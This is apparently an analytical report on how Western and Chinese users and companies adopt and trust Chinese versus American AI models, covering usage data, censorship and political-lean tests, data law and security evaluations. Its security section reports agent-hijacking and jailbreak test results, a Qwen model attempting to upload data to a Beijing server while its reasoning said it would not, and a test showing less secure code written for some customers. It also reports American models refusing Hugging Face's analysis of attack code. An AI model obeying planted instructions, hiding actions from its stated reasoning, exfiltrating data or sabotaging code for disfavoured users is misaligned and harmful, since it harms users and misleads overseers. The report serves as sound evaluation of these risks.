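Western users can choose between Chinese and American models much more freely than Chinese users can. *The great AI Irony* (Amir, 2026) contrasts China's restrictions on foreign AI with Western companies adopting DeepSeek because it is cheaper. American companies also shut Chinese users out. Osawa reported in *Anthropic's ID Verification Imperils Chinese Founders* that Chinese businesses had been getting around Anthropic's ban on use in China until the company began asking some customers for photo ID. The co-founder of one Beijing start-up lost his access to Claude Code that week.

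Many Chinese people therefore reach ChatGPT through software that disguises their location, or through a middleman's relay service. *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models* (Jiang, 2026) reports that China's Ministry of State Security warned developers in June 2026 that these services could leak their data. A Chinese user who calls ChatGPT unreliable or unsafe may be describing the relay service, which would exaggerate the home advantage in the 405-person survey. But the survey also left out everyone who had never tried a foreign tool, and they probably favour Chinese AI more, so their absence would understate the advantage. Nobody has measured either bias.

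Restrictions can also make a product more attractive. Huang and colleagues suggest that Chinese people who trust the government less see a block on a foreign model as a sign of the model's independence. The Reddit user reasoned similarly in arguing that if Washington blocks DeepSeek, it must be exactly what people need.

Home preference can explain some of Americans' wariness of DeepSeek. Europeans also trust European firms more with their data, but home preference can't explain why they would choose ChatGPT over DeepSeek, since both are foreign to them.

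Opinions in China also form under different conditions. Chinese news coverage of DeepSeek was less negative than Western coverage. Reddit users who suspected Grok of serving Elon Musk's politics could say so openly, but Chinese people have reason to be careful about criticising anything linked to the state, even in an anonymous survey. Zhang (2025), in *Affective counterpublics under constraint*, studied 20,037 posts about AI ethics on Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to X, from August 2023 to January 2025. Official and institutional accounts promoted compliance with the rules, while ordinary users often turned to satire. A word-counting program could mistake a satirical compliment for praise, so Chinese posts may make domestic AI look more trusted than it is.

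## What people and companies use, whatever they say

Western users can choose freely between American and Chinese models, so their choices are useful evidence to compare with their poll answers. The Western public has mostly stayed with American chatbots, but software developers have not. By July 2026, American companies were sending more than half of their traffic on one popular service to Chinese models. Polls and traffic counts have mostly measured different people, so together they don't show that people who say they distrust Chinese AI use it anyway.

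### DeepSeek's app since January 2025

DeepSeek's app topped both American app stores in January 2025 but has not kept that position. Store charts reflect recent downloads, so an app can reach first place and lose most of its users within weeks. Counts of regular users are a better measure of use.

*7月海外AI应用市场分析* (2026), a commercial round-up on the Chinese news site 中华网, ranks AI apps by monthly users outside China in July 2026. ChatGPT had about 1 billion, Gemini came second after growing 6.8% in a month, and DeepSeek was in the top ten. The article gives no figure for DeepSeek, and its ranking also counts users in non-Western countries such as India, Brazil and Indonesia. Nobody seems to publish a count of DeepSeek's users in North America and Europe alone, though Morning Consult's polling suggests active use in the United States has barely grown.

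The larger figures quoted for DeepSeek mostly describe China. 杜 and 罗 (2026), in *AI App月报*, a monthly review of the Chinese app market, put DeepSeek at 139 million monthly users in July 2026, down 15.9% from June. Such counts also depend heavily on the source. In that review's data, ByteDance's Doubao had more than 500 million users every month from March to July. But another firm, QuestMobile, counted only 499 million users in May across all of China's AI-native apps, according to TechNode's *QuestMobile* (2026).

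The newest figure is for DeepSeek's agent platform, where a model carries out multi-step tasks. Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek’s AI Agent Platform Hits 1.54 Million Daily Users* (2026) reports that daily users rose from about 271,000 at the end of September to 1.54 million by early November. The figure counts only people who connect to DeepSeek's own servers, and it does not separate Western users from Chinese ones.

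ChatGPT passed 1 billion monthly app users in June 2026, faster than any app before it, according to TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026). In the same month, TechNews' *研調：ChatGPT 全球市占跌破 50% 仍為最受歡迎 AI 助理* (2026) reported that ChatGPT's share of the AI assistant market had dropped below 50% because people had begun switching between it and Gemini, Claude and Grok. Users are therefore trying other chatbots, but mainly American ones.

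The difference in revenue is even larger. ChatGPT's app earned more than $200 million from in-app purchases in July alone. DeepSeek's total revenue for the first seven months of 2026 was about $71 million, according to a report cited in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026).

Some Chinese AI apps that do not compete with ChatGPT have found a Western audience. 中华网 lists Talkie, which lets people chat with invented characters, among the leading AI apps that Chinese companies sell abroad, with more than 30 million monthly users. Dootchi, a similar app from a Chinese team, reached 4 million downloads in three months and did especially well in Latin America and the United States. Users cannot tell from either name where the app comes from, and both apps could run on any company's model. Their success is weak evidence about trust in Chinese models, but it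 suggests that many people do not check where an app comes from before they confide in it.

### What a download of a model counts

Developers get open-weight models mainly from Hugging Face, a website where companies and individuals publish model files. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) has the fullest count of downloads, covering about 1,500 language models. Lambert runs a campaign for better American open models, so he has a reason to stress how far the United States has fallen behind, but he and Brand explain their method and its weaknesses in detail. The table shows total downloads since November 2023.

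| Developer's location | By March 2025 | By March 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 97 million | 1,150 million | 11.9 times |
| United States | 177 million | 723 million | 4.1 times |
| Europe | 65 million | 163 million | 2.5 times |

Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025. Their lead is larger in derivatives, the new models that people make by training an existing one further. In February 2026, 70% of new derivatives were based on a Chinese model, up from 10% in November 2023. Nearly all of those were based on Alibaba's Qwen models.

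A download is any request for a model's files. A programmer whose automated tests fetch the model every night adds a download each time, while a company that fetches it once and serves it to 10,000 employees adds only one. Hugging Face's figures also give the developer's country, not the downloader's, so a download by a student in Chengdu counts the same as one by a bank in Frankfurt.

Most downloads are of small models that few people would use as chatbots. Hugging Face's analysis for August 2026, as summarized in The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), found that models with fewer than 1 billion parameters accounted for 83% of all downloads, and models with more than 100 billion for 1%. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion, falls within that 1%. The split by country also covers only part of the total. In the spring, Hugging Face (2026) found that individuals and groups with no clear home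 country made about half of the models downloaded.

The largest download figure in circulation comes from Alibaba, which has an interest in a high count. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reported that the company claimed 3 billion downloads of Qwen in six months, a figure that later appeared in CBS's story about censorship. Lambert and Brand counted 154 million Qwen downloads in February 2026, which at that rate would make about 920 million in six months. Either downloads more than tripled soon afterwards, or Alibaba included models that Lambert and Brand left out, such as image generators.

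Size distorts comparisons between models, because developers download small ones far more often. Lambert and Brand therefore compare each model with others of its size:

adoption score = D ÷ C

where D is the number of downloads a model has had after a given number of days, and C is the number that the tenth most popular model of similar size had at the same age. A score above 1 puts the model in the top ten for its size.

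On this measure, Chinese models have no general advantage. OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model scored about 20 after 180 days, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super scored 19 after two weeks. DeepSeek V3.2 and Zhipu's GLM-4.7 stayed below 1, although GLM-5 reached 20 after a month. Developers seem to adopt good American open models quickly. Their heavy use of Chinese models may therefore have more to do with the small supply of American ones than with a liking for China.

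Scientists also concentrate on Qwen. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) examined research papers that used language models. Among papers that used only one model family, Chinese families made up 60.5% of the open-weight choices, and Qwen alone made up nearly half. Google's Gemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss appeared in 1.9% and 0.7% of papers. The count is worldwide and includes researchers in China, so these shares do not describe Western scientists specifically.

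### What a share of tokens counts

OpenRouter is a marketplace where developers can choose among hundreds of models through one account. It publishes how many tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write, each model handles. In a study of 2025 traffic, OpenRouter found that Chinese open models' share had risen from 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks, according to ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage* (2025). By August 2026, Chinese models had more than 60% of all traffic on the platform and American models had about 30%, according to Fortune (2026).

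OpenRouter is more useful here than Hugging Face because it also has figures for American companies. The first two rows below come from Quartz (2026) and the last from Fortune.

| Period | Chinese models' share of American companies' tokens |
|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 4.5% |
| Each week from 8 February to early July 2026 | 30% to 46% |
| Mid-July 2026 | 58% |

Estimates of Chinese models' share differ, but all show the same clear trend. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) cites an estimate of 63% for the first week of July, well above the peak that Quartz reported that same week.

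Chinese newspapers have overstated what these numbers cover. In the state-run *Global Times*, Chu's *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (2026) reports that "AI models worldwide" processed 172 trillion tokens in a week, although the figure covers only OpenRouter. *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026), from the Chinese business news service Yicai Global, is more careful, noting that the platform's data leave out developers' own services, the big cloud companies, models that firms run themselves and consumer apps. The data therefore exclude the main customers of American AI, the companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

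Yicai Global's own comparison is also easy to misread, because its national totals seem to cover only the nine most-used models, six Chinese and three American. For the week ending 22 November 2026, it gives Chinese models 111 trillion tokens, American models 19 trillion, and the whole platform 210 trillion. The top four models, all Chinese, add up to 103 trillion, which leaves a plausible 8 trillion for the other two Chinese models. About 80 trillion tokens went to models outside the top nine, so the Chinese share of all tokens was at least 53% but could have been much higher. A partial list may also explain why China Daily's *Chinese AI models gain favor overseas* (2026) reported in early August that Chinese models had 14 times the American traffic, when Fortune's figures for the same month imply a ratio of about two to one.

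Use of American models on OpenRouter grew even as their share fell. The platform's total traffic was 7 trillion tokens a week in November 2025. A year later, the three American models in the top nine together handled more than two and a half times that amount. Chinese models account for most of the platform's growth, much of which may be work that nobody would have paid an American company to do.

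Token counts do not show how many people use a model either. An automated agent that rereads a long file at every step can use more tokens in an afternoon than an office worker uses in a year. Token use and customer numbers can also grow at very different rates. Quartz reported that in the first full week after the release of Zhipu's GLM-5.2, the model's daily tokens grew about 27 times and its customers about 80 times on Vercel, an American company that hosts websites and gives developers access to many models.

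Token counts also don't measure spending. OpenRouter's data specialist told CNBC that open Chinese models cost 60% to 90% less than the best American ones. If Chinese models handle 60% of the tokens at those prices, they account for between 13% and 38% of the spending.

Spending data from Ramp, which makes expense-management software for American firms, show a smaller shift. Nolan reports that 6.1% of the firms that paid for AI in July 2026 paid for a platform that serves open models, up from 4.5% in January. Anthropic's share was 43.5% and OpenAI's 39.7%. The 6.1% doesn't measure use of Chinese AI directly, because it includes firms that use only American open models and misses firms that run a Chinese model themselves or rent one from a large cloud company. Still, the figure suggests that OpenRouter's customers are unusual.

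### Western products built on Chinese models

In June 2026, Flo Crivello, chief executive of the American AI start-up Lindy, announced that the company had moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek V4. Anthropic, which makes Claude, had been Lindy's biggest expense, larger than the payroll for its more than two dozen employees. In the NPR story *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models*, published by WNYC, Crivello called the switch "a very, very simple business decision" because DeepSeek was ten times cheaper.

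Price was also part of the reason Thomson Reuters, which sells information and software to lawyers, chose a Chinese model. Nolan reported in August 2026 that the company had adapted Qwen to make its own model, Thomson-1, for document-review tasks that had previously run on Claude. Its technology chief, Joel Hron, said that firms can get good results at lower cost by specializing a strong open model. Harvey, a legal software company that counts OpenAI among its investors, said it built its Tenet model on Kimi K3 because of performance. By Harvey's own account, Tenet beat both the original Kimi and the leading American models on complex legal tasks.

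Law firms handle some of the most confidential documents in business, so these two cases are a hard test of whether a Chinese origin puts customers off. Both companies disclosed the origin. They trained their own versions, which required copies of the weights, so they did not have to send clients' documents to Alibaba or Moonshot. But Nolan quotes no lawyers who use either product, and it is too early to know whether any clients left.

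The case of Ox Alpha, a model released without its maker's name in August 2026, makes it easier to see how users react to the origin itself. Developers reviewed it enthusiastically over a weekend, and then Z.ai confirmed that it had made the model and renamed it GLM-5.3-Flash. The news does not seem to have driven many users away. In early October the model was the second most used on OpenRouter, with 12.2 trillion tokens a week, and its traffic was the same in late November. New users may have replaced some who left, and some early reviewers probably guessed where the model came from, but few products come closer to a test in which people judge a model before learning its national origin.

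Other companies use Chinese models internally. Coinbase, the cryptocurrency exchange, made GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.7 the default tools for its engineers and cut its AI costs by nearly half, according to its chief executive, Brian Armstrong. China Daily, a state newspaper, reported his remarks as a sign of Chinese models' popularity, but the savings also came from sending easy tasks to cheaper models and reusing earlier results. The same article cites unnamed sources who say that Tesla is testing Qwen for its cars in China, which would not be evidence of Western demand even if true.

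Hugging Face used a Chinese model because American ones refused a task, although critics usually complain about what Chinese AI refuses to discuss. After an AI agent broke into its systems, Hugging Face asked leading closed models to analyse the captured attack code. Their safety rules made them decline, so the company used a copy of GLM-5.2 on its own machines.

These companies are a biased sample because they all disclosed which model they used. A firm that quietly put Qwen into its customer-service chatbot would not appear in any of these reports. Developers can often look up a derivative's parent model on Hugging Face, which lists it when the uploader supplies it, but customers of a finished product cannot. According to The AI Wire's summary, most American open releases with more than 100 billion parameters in 2026 were built on Chinese models, so someone who chooses one of these American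 releases to avoid Chinese AI may be using it anyway.

### Companies that stay away

Companies rarely announce that they have rejected a model, so most of the evidence about refusals is second-hand. In a passage from *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models* (2025) that Willison quoted, Nathan Lambert wrote that people "vastly underestimate" how many companies cannot use Qwen or DeepSeek because the models are Chinese, but he gave no number and named no company.

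The companies Lambert describes refuse Chinese models even when the models would run entirely on the companies' own machines, and even when the people in charge understand that weights cannot send data back to their maker. They worry about the training data, which the developers keep secret. Nobody can prove that a model will not insert a hidden weakness into the code it writes, or that it will not bring what Lambert calls the "indirect influence of Chinese values on Western business systems". American developers also keep their training data secret, so the firms that refuse must trust them more for some other reason, such as laws the firms know and courts they can use.

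These refusals may involve no personal distrust. An engineer willing to use Qwen may work for a bank whose lawyers forbid it, or sell to a government agency that bans DeepSeek. Ramp's figures don't show how common this is, because the 94% of AI-buying firms that paid for no model-serving platform include those that refuse Chinese models, those that use them in other ways and those that never considered them.

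Large American cloud companies have been willing to negotiate. Nolan cites a Reuters report that Moonshot was in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google about hosting Kimi K3, and wanted up to 30% of the revenue. Unsettled points included the revenue split, access to data and checks on how many tokens customers use. These are mainly commercial questions, though European and American users also worry about access to data.

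### Why developers and the public choose differently

Price matters much more to companies than to individual users. A start-up pays for every token, so a tenfold price difference can decide whether it survives. Most people pay nothing for ChatGPT, so DeepSeek cannot offer them a lower price. ChatGPT's in-app income is a little over $200 million a month, or about 20 cents per user, excluding subscriptions bought on the web. Curt Meinhold, a technology executive in North Carolina who uses DeepSeek to find business leads, told Fortune (2026) that most people don't need the strongest American models, only "something good enough", but a model that is only good enough gives people who already have a free chatbot no reason to switch.

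Companies do not seem willing to pay much extra for the best model either. Nolan reports that Anthropic's Fable 5, then widely considered the most advanced model on sale, made up only 6% of the tokens that Ramp's customers bought from Anthropic. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, argues that businesses will not pay more when a cheaper model does the job. If that is right, these customers chose cheaper American models for the same reason that others chose Chinese ones, and cheaper American models could win back customers even if opinions of China stayed the same. Gordner, of the start-up Comment.io, told NPR that American companies might instead raise prices as they come under pressure to make a profit.

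Forum users often discuss the advantages of running a model on their own machines, but hardly any ordinary users can do this. A company can, and can also adapt the model to its own data, but someone with only a phone will use the official app. The public is therefore mostly offered the version of Chinese AI that people distrust most, while developers can choose one without the main drawback.

Ordinary users are also more influenced by habit than developers are. On OpenRouter a developer can replace one model with another by changing a line of code, and a team can test both on the same tasks. A ChatGPT user who moves to another app has to leave old conversations behind. But habit is only part of the explanation, since many people have recently started using Gemini, Claude or Grok alongside ChatGPT.

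Low brand awareness helps to explain why they did not add DeepSeek or Kimi. Most Americans in Morning Consult's polling had not heard of DeepSeek, while Google can put Gemini on phones and in its search engine. Developers see Chinese models ranked beside American ones, so they hear about a new Kimi model within days. Distrust may still play a part for the public, but people who have never heard of a product cannot have rejected it for being Chinese.

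### Whether people say one thing and do another

The Americans who worry about a Chinese lead in AI may not be the ones who put DeepSeek first in the app stores. RAND contrasts that worry with Americans' "strong appetite" for Chinese technology, citing DeepSeek's ranking. But it also found that 28% of adults, or about 75 million people, rated their concern at 5 or lower out of 10. The app had been downloaded 1.6 million times by 25 January 2025. Even if Americans had made all of those downloads, they would be about 0.6% of the country's roughly 270 million adults, so the less worried group could have put DeepSeek at the top of the charts by itself.

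RAND's other example, TikTok, does show some overlap. A third of adults use it and 72% were worried. Together that is about 105%, so if both figures are right, at least 5% of adults must be in both groups. But a person can be worried and still use the app without being inconsistent.

Polls and token counts differ mostly because they measure different groups. Pollsters survey the public, about two-thirds of whom have no opinion of DeepSeek. OpenRouter counts tokens from software written by a small number of developers who were already comparing prices. Customers of Lindy or Coinbase form a third group, who use products made with Chinese models but did not choose the models and may not know about them. No one has asked all three groups the same questions.

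People who have both stated an opinion and had a real choice could be acting quite consistently with what they said. Many of the AI users in Artificial Analysis's survey accepted Chinese models on condition that they ran outside China, and open weights make that possible. OpenRouter's token counts do not show how many customers insisted on this condition, because they group tokens by the model's developer, regardless of whose servers processed them.

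A company's decision to use a model is also poor evidence of trust. Crivello may think DeepSeek's makers are honest, or he may have no view and just need a model that does the work for a tenth of the price. Heavy use by developers is good evidence of functionality trust, since developers don't build products on models they expect to fail. It is weak evidence of human-like trust, the only kind that the Chinese label lowered in the experiment with American participants.

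## Whether the distrust is justified: tests of the models and government restrictions

Developers who build on Chinese models trust them to do the work, but wary users may still be right to doubt the models' honesty or the safety of their own data. Tests support several of their worries. On average, Chinese models' answers to political questions favor Beijing more than American models' answers do, and DeepSeek's own app sends users' personal data to China, where the authorities can demand it. But Chinese models vary widely, and running a copy outside China removes some of the risks, so nationality alone is a crude guide to which products deserve distrust.

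### What Chinese law requires of a chatbot

China's main rules on what chatbots may say are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since 15 August 2023. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) explains how they work. The Measures require "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. A company whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before launch. The regulator recorded 238 such registrations in 2024. It also audits how models answer politically sensitive questions, and companies that break the rules face penalties.

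Officials let companies decide what to block, as they do with social media, so a company that fears a penalty has reason to block too much. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, it refused, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong.

Article 2 limits the Measures to services offered to the public in China, so they do not require Alibaba to censor the copy of Qwen that a Canadian downloads. But training a separate version for foreigners would cost money, which is probably one reason foreign users get much of the same censorship.

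Pan and Xu also ran the *PNAS Nexus* test in which Chinese models refused more political questions than other models did. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% (ChatGLM) and 60% (BaiChuan) of the questions, and DeepSeek refused about 36%. None of the five American models refused more than 2.8%. Some answers were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

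DeepSeek's 36% refusal rate is far above the under 2% that researchers in California found for R1. The two tests used different questions, and the 36% applies only to questions in Chinese, so a Western user can't tell from either figure how often to expect a refusal.

The refusals do not prove that the law caused them, because Chinese models might also refuse more if censors had already filtered their training text or if their makers had less money and skill. Pan and Xu tested both explanations indirectly. If filtered Chinese text were the main cause, asking in English should close most of the gap with American models, but a large gap remained. If limited resources were the cause, the gap should be just as large on less sensitive topics, but it was much smaller on the 30 they tested. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the test from before the Measures took effect, refused least, although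 this may be because it originated at a university.

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) reports a more direct test that changed only the country in a political request. Chinese models were much more likely to refuse when the request concerned China than when it concerned a foreign or fictional country. They also tended to refuse requests that could help people organise, even peacefully and in support of the government. A model built only to praise the government would not be expected to refuse such requests. The pattern fits Chinese censors' known concern with crowds, and ordinary differences in training text would not easily produce it.

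### How pro-China the models are

Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, published a broader test in October 2026. It put hundreds of sensitive questions about China to models from several countries, in five languages (Ozerov, 2026, *How pro-China are Chinese models?*). An answer counts as pro-China if it agrees with official positions, makes the Chinese government look good by Western liberal-democratic standards, or argues in favour of government authority. Scores run from −1 (least pro-China) to +1 (most pro-China), with 0 for a mixed answer.

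Refusals are harder to score, so Ozerov lets readers count them as 0, count them as +1 or leave them out. The choice can reverse a result. If a model criticises China in 40 of 100 answers (−1 each), sides with it in 20 (+1 each) and refuses 40 times, its average score is −0.2 when refusals count as 0 and +0.2 when they count as +1.

| Treatment of the 40 refusals | Calculation | Lean |
|---|---|---|
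| Count as 0 | (20 − 40) ÷ 100 | −0.20 |
| Count as +1 | (20 + 40 − 40) ÷ 100 | +0.20 |
| Leave out | (20 − 40) ÷ 60 | −0.33 |

The choice matters most for DeepSeek's latest model, which often refuses political questions. Other recent Chinese models rarely refuse and often endorse official positions instead.

In Vals AI's ranking of 25 models, the six most pro-China are all Chinese, led by DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3.8 Max and including Kimi K3. GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.7 are at the other end. Below the top six, Chinese and non-Chinese models are mixed. South Korea's Solar Pro 4 and an American model, Laguna S 2.1, rank as more pro-China than some Chinese models, and MiMo V2.6 Pro, from the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi, ranks as less pro-China than Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Someone who chose Gemini over MiMo because MiMo is Chinese would not get a less pro-China model by this measure.

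Some Chinese models criticise their government outright. When Vals AI asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3-Flash answered yes and said that the United Nations, journalists and others had documented the violations.

The scores measure distance from a Western liberal point of view, not accuracy. A true statement that favours the Chinese government, such as one about the fall in poverty, could count as pro-China.

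Most of the models, including American ones, gave more pro-China answers in Simplified Chinese than in English, though the difference was much larger for the Chinese models. American developers do not answer to the Chinese regulator, so part of the effect probably comes from the training text. Telling a model it was working for a US company generally reduced its pro-China lean, and running Chinese models as coding agents seems to have reduced it too. An engineer who uses Kimi in English to write software therefore probably sees much less of the lean than a student who asks it about Taiwan in Chinese.

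The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the US Commerce Department, found a similar gap between languages in an earlier Kimi model, Kimi K2 Thinking. It measured how many Chinese Communist Party talking points appeared in the model's answers. The share was about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English and lower still in Spanish and Arabic.

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, found less difference between languages than CAISI did. It tested five Chinese chatbots on ten false claims from pro-China and state media, and they behaved almost identically in English and Mandarin. The Decoder's *China exports state propaganda with low-cost open source AI models* reports that the chatbots repeated a claim or failed to correct it 60% of the time. The test used only ten claims, and the 60% figure does not separate repeating a claim from failing to correct it.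 The result may also differ from CAISI's because Kimi was not among the five chatbots.

The German AI company Aleph Alpha ran a larger test, covering 967 sensitive topics. According to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot gave balanced answers in only 17% to 41% of cases. Aleph Alpha competes with these companies, and "balanced" is a matter of judgement, but even in its figures the best Chinese model gave balanced answers more than twice as often as the worst.

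### American models have leanings too

For *Do language models favor their home countries?* (2025), Chang, Weener and colleagues asked DeepSeek, GPT-4o mini, Grok and the French model Mistral to rate world leaders and countries from 1 to 5, thousands of times. DeepSeek rated Xi Jinping higher than the other three did, especially in Simplified Chinese. But it consistently rated the French president, Emmanuel Macron, above Xi, and it rated Taiwan and Japan highest among places. It rated Xi slightly below neutral on human rights.

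The other models did not simply favour their own countries either. All four, including the two American ones, rated Donald Trump negatively and Joe Biden positively. Mistral did not rate Macron higher than the others did, and Grok rated Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, very highly while Elon Musk was attacking him. Chang and colleagues think models mostly take on the views in their training text, much of which is in English. Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, also concluded that American values persist in Chinese models.

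DeepSeek's answers also showed signs of deliberate limits. While working out a rating of Xi, it wrote that it should acknowledge his role in China's development "while avoiding commentary on domestic policies". In its final answer, it pledged resolute support for his leadership. A model could pick up admiration for Xi from newspapers, but DeepSeek's plan to avoid domestic policies looks more like the result of training for compliance.

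In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures and judged how positive each description was. Chinese and Western models differed, but so did models from the same country. American models differed significantly from one another on progressive values, and Chinese models aimed at foreign users differed from those aimed at users in China.

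Zhang (2025), in *Sensitive Prompts and Cultural Contexts*, put the same questions to three Chinese chatbots (DeepSeek, Doubao and Ernie) and two American ones (ChatGPT and Claude). All three Chinese chatbots refused to say how many people died in the Tiananmen crackdown, while both American ones gave a range of estimates. When asked why the Communist Party suppresses dissent, Ernie denied that it does. The American chatbots sometimes showed a negative attitude towards China, but ChatGPT also credited the Party with reducing poverty. The test was small and relied on the researcher's reading of the answers. Its questions were about subjects that are sensitive in China, so it could not show what an American chatbot might avoid.

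American models sometimes refuse as often as Chinese ones. In *Model Audit*, a test of how models describe political leaders and institutions in Chinese and English, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8% of the prompts and DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 22.5%. Google may have wanted to keep its model out of politics, so a refusal rate alone is poor evidence that a model protects a government. American models can also repeat Beijing's positions. Ozerov found that some models, including OpenAI's latest image model, used official Chinese terms implying that Taiwan is part of China during routine tasks.

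The main difference is that no American regulator makes developers take the government's side. Chinese developers all face the same rules at home, but their models do not all give the same answers, as MiMo and GLM-5.3-Flash show.

### When the lean reaches unpolitical work

Political bias can also affect decisions that do not look political. IANS's *Biased Chinese AI models gain ground as firms look to cut costs* (2026) summarises an article in The Strategist, an Australian policy site, about decision models, which make automated choices. Those built on Chinese models tended not to choose job applicants whose interests included supporting independence for Xinjiang, and were likely to remove jokes about Xi from a discussion board. The bias appeared even in decision models from Western companies. A rejected applicant would be unlikely to discover the bias, whereas a chatbot's user can at least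 see a refusal.

The rules can also distort answers about other countries. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from the Central European research institute CEIAS, found that some Chinese models answered questions about human rights or minorities elsewhere by repeating China's official positions, sometimes without mentioning the country they were asked about.

Developers can reduce a model's lean towards China by modifying it. Interpretic AI asked Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B 113 sensitive questions in Chinese, and a language model judged 98 of the answers to be censored. After Interpretic edited the weights, only 4 were. According to *中國開放權重模型 Qwen 的審查與程式碼差距量測*, Interpretic did not say which language model it used as the judge, and it warned that a substantive answer may still be wrong. Ozerov found that some retrained versions of Qwen leaned less towards China,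 but that the original lean could still appear.

### Who can demand the data

When DeepSeek's app became famous, its privacy policy covered the collection of account details, everything users typed or uploaded, chat history, device information and typing rhythm. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support and cooperate with state intelligence work, and a company has little chance of resisting a demand in court. Nobody has published proof that Chinese officials have read DeepSeek users' chats, but any such demand would probably be secret.

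European privacy law lets companies send personal data abroad only if the data remains protected to a comparable standard. The European Commission decided in 2023 that American companies certified under an agreement with the US government meet that standard. It has made no such decision for China, so DeepSeek has to provide its own safeguards.

Two European authorities found DeepSeek's response inadequate. On 30 January 2025 Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, after DeepSeek had replied that European law did not apply to it. In June 2025 Berlin's data-protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, concluded that the app's transfers of data to China were unlawful and reported the app to Apple and Google so that they could consider removing it from their German stores. Both authorities objected that DeepSeek had not shown that it protected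 the data, so neither needed to show that anyone had spied on users.

American AI companies have faced European regulators too. The Garante blocked ChatGPT at the end of March 2023 because it doubted that OpenAI had a legal basis for training on personal data and because the service did not check users' ages. ChatGPT returned about four weeks later, after OpenAI made changes. In April 2025 Ireland's regulator began investigating whether X had lawfully used Europeans' posts to train Grok. The privacy group noyb filed a complaint in Norway after ChatGPT falsely described a man as the murderer of his children.

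These cases mostly concern how American companies use data and whether their models' answers are accurate, while the DeepSeek decisions concern where the data go and whether European rules apply. But under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities can also require American companies to hand over data they store abroad. Europeans do have more ways to complain about the American services, because the companies have European offices and have generally dealt with regulators there.

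### Security tests and who runs them

CAISI tested three DeepSeek models against four American ones in September 2025. DeepSeek's most secure model was on average 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow instructions that an attacker had planted in a web page or email read by an AI agent, an attack known as agent hijacking. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, a way of wording requests to get round a model's safety rules, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

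CAISI had a political mandate. The White House's AI plan told it to assess "adversary AI", and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced the results as proof that "American AI dominates". That is a reason for caution about which comparisons CAISI chose and stressed, but not for dismissing the results. DeepSeek's weights are public, so an outside laboratory could repeat the tests, and the gaps are too large for small choices of method to explain. However, the results cover models from 2025, and newer Chinese models may do better or worse.

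Neither weakness suggests that the Chinese government planted anything. A model that is easy to hijack endangers the people who use it as an agent, wherever it runs, while one that is easy to jailbreak mainly endangers other people by helping criminals. Looser rules can also be useful, as they were when Hugging Face analysed the attack on its systems.

The newer results are less open to suspicion because British government testers worked on them with American ones. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking. In one of ten attempts, it completed a simulated attack on a company network that had no active defenders. The best American models did so more often, but the testers had switched off some of those models' safeguards to measure their capabilities. The versions sold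 to the public keep those safeguards.

Tests for hidden hostile behaviour have come mainly from companies with something to sell. Cohere's warning about Qwen followed a security test in which the model tried to send data to an Alibaba Cloud storage server in Beijing. AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) adds that the model's reasoning had indicated that it would not do this. That mismatch is worrying in an agent, but the attempted upload need not have been planned, because a model trained on many programs that store files with Alibaba Cloud could reproduce such an address. Companies can also prevent such uploads by blocking the agent's internet access.

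Hirundo, which evaluates and corrects open models for companies, tested whether Qwen3-Coder writes less secure code for some customers. It repeatedly asked the model for the same small web service, changing only the customer named in the instructions. Attackers could break into 70% of the services written for an American defence contractor and 59% of those written for a Chinese one. Nearly half of the services written for a Hong Kong democracy group let any logged-in user read everyone's private notes, compared with about a third of those for a neutral customer.

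If other teams confirm the result, it would matter even to companies that run Qwen on their own machines. But Hirundo tested one small model and chose the task with the clearest gap from a set of eleven, so the effect may be weaker or absent in most code. Hirundo also said it could not tell whether anyone had put the gap there on purpose. As of 1 November 2026, anoni.net had found no independent replication.

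Independent tests remain scarce partly because governments were slow to publish theirs. A former American official says in Just Security that CAISI tested R1 within a week of its release, but that the results then stalled inside the government. He also complains that Chinese developers do not publish rigorous evaluations as American developers do. Kimi K3 was the first Chinese model that Britain's institute assessed individually.

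### What governments have restricted

Western governments have mostly restricted what their own staff may use. The table lists some of the main measures.

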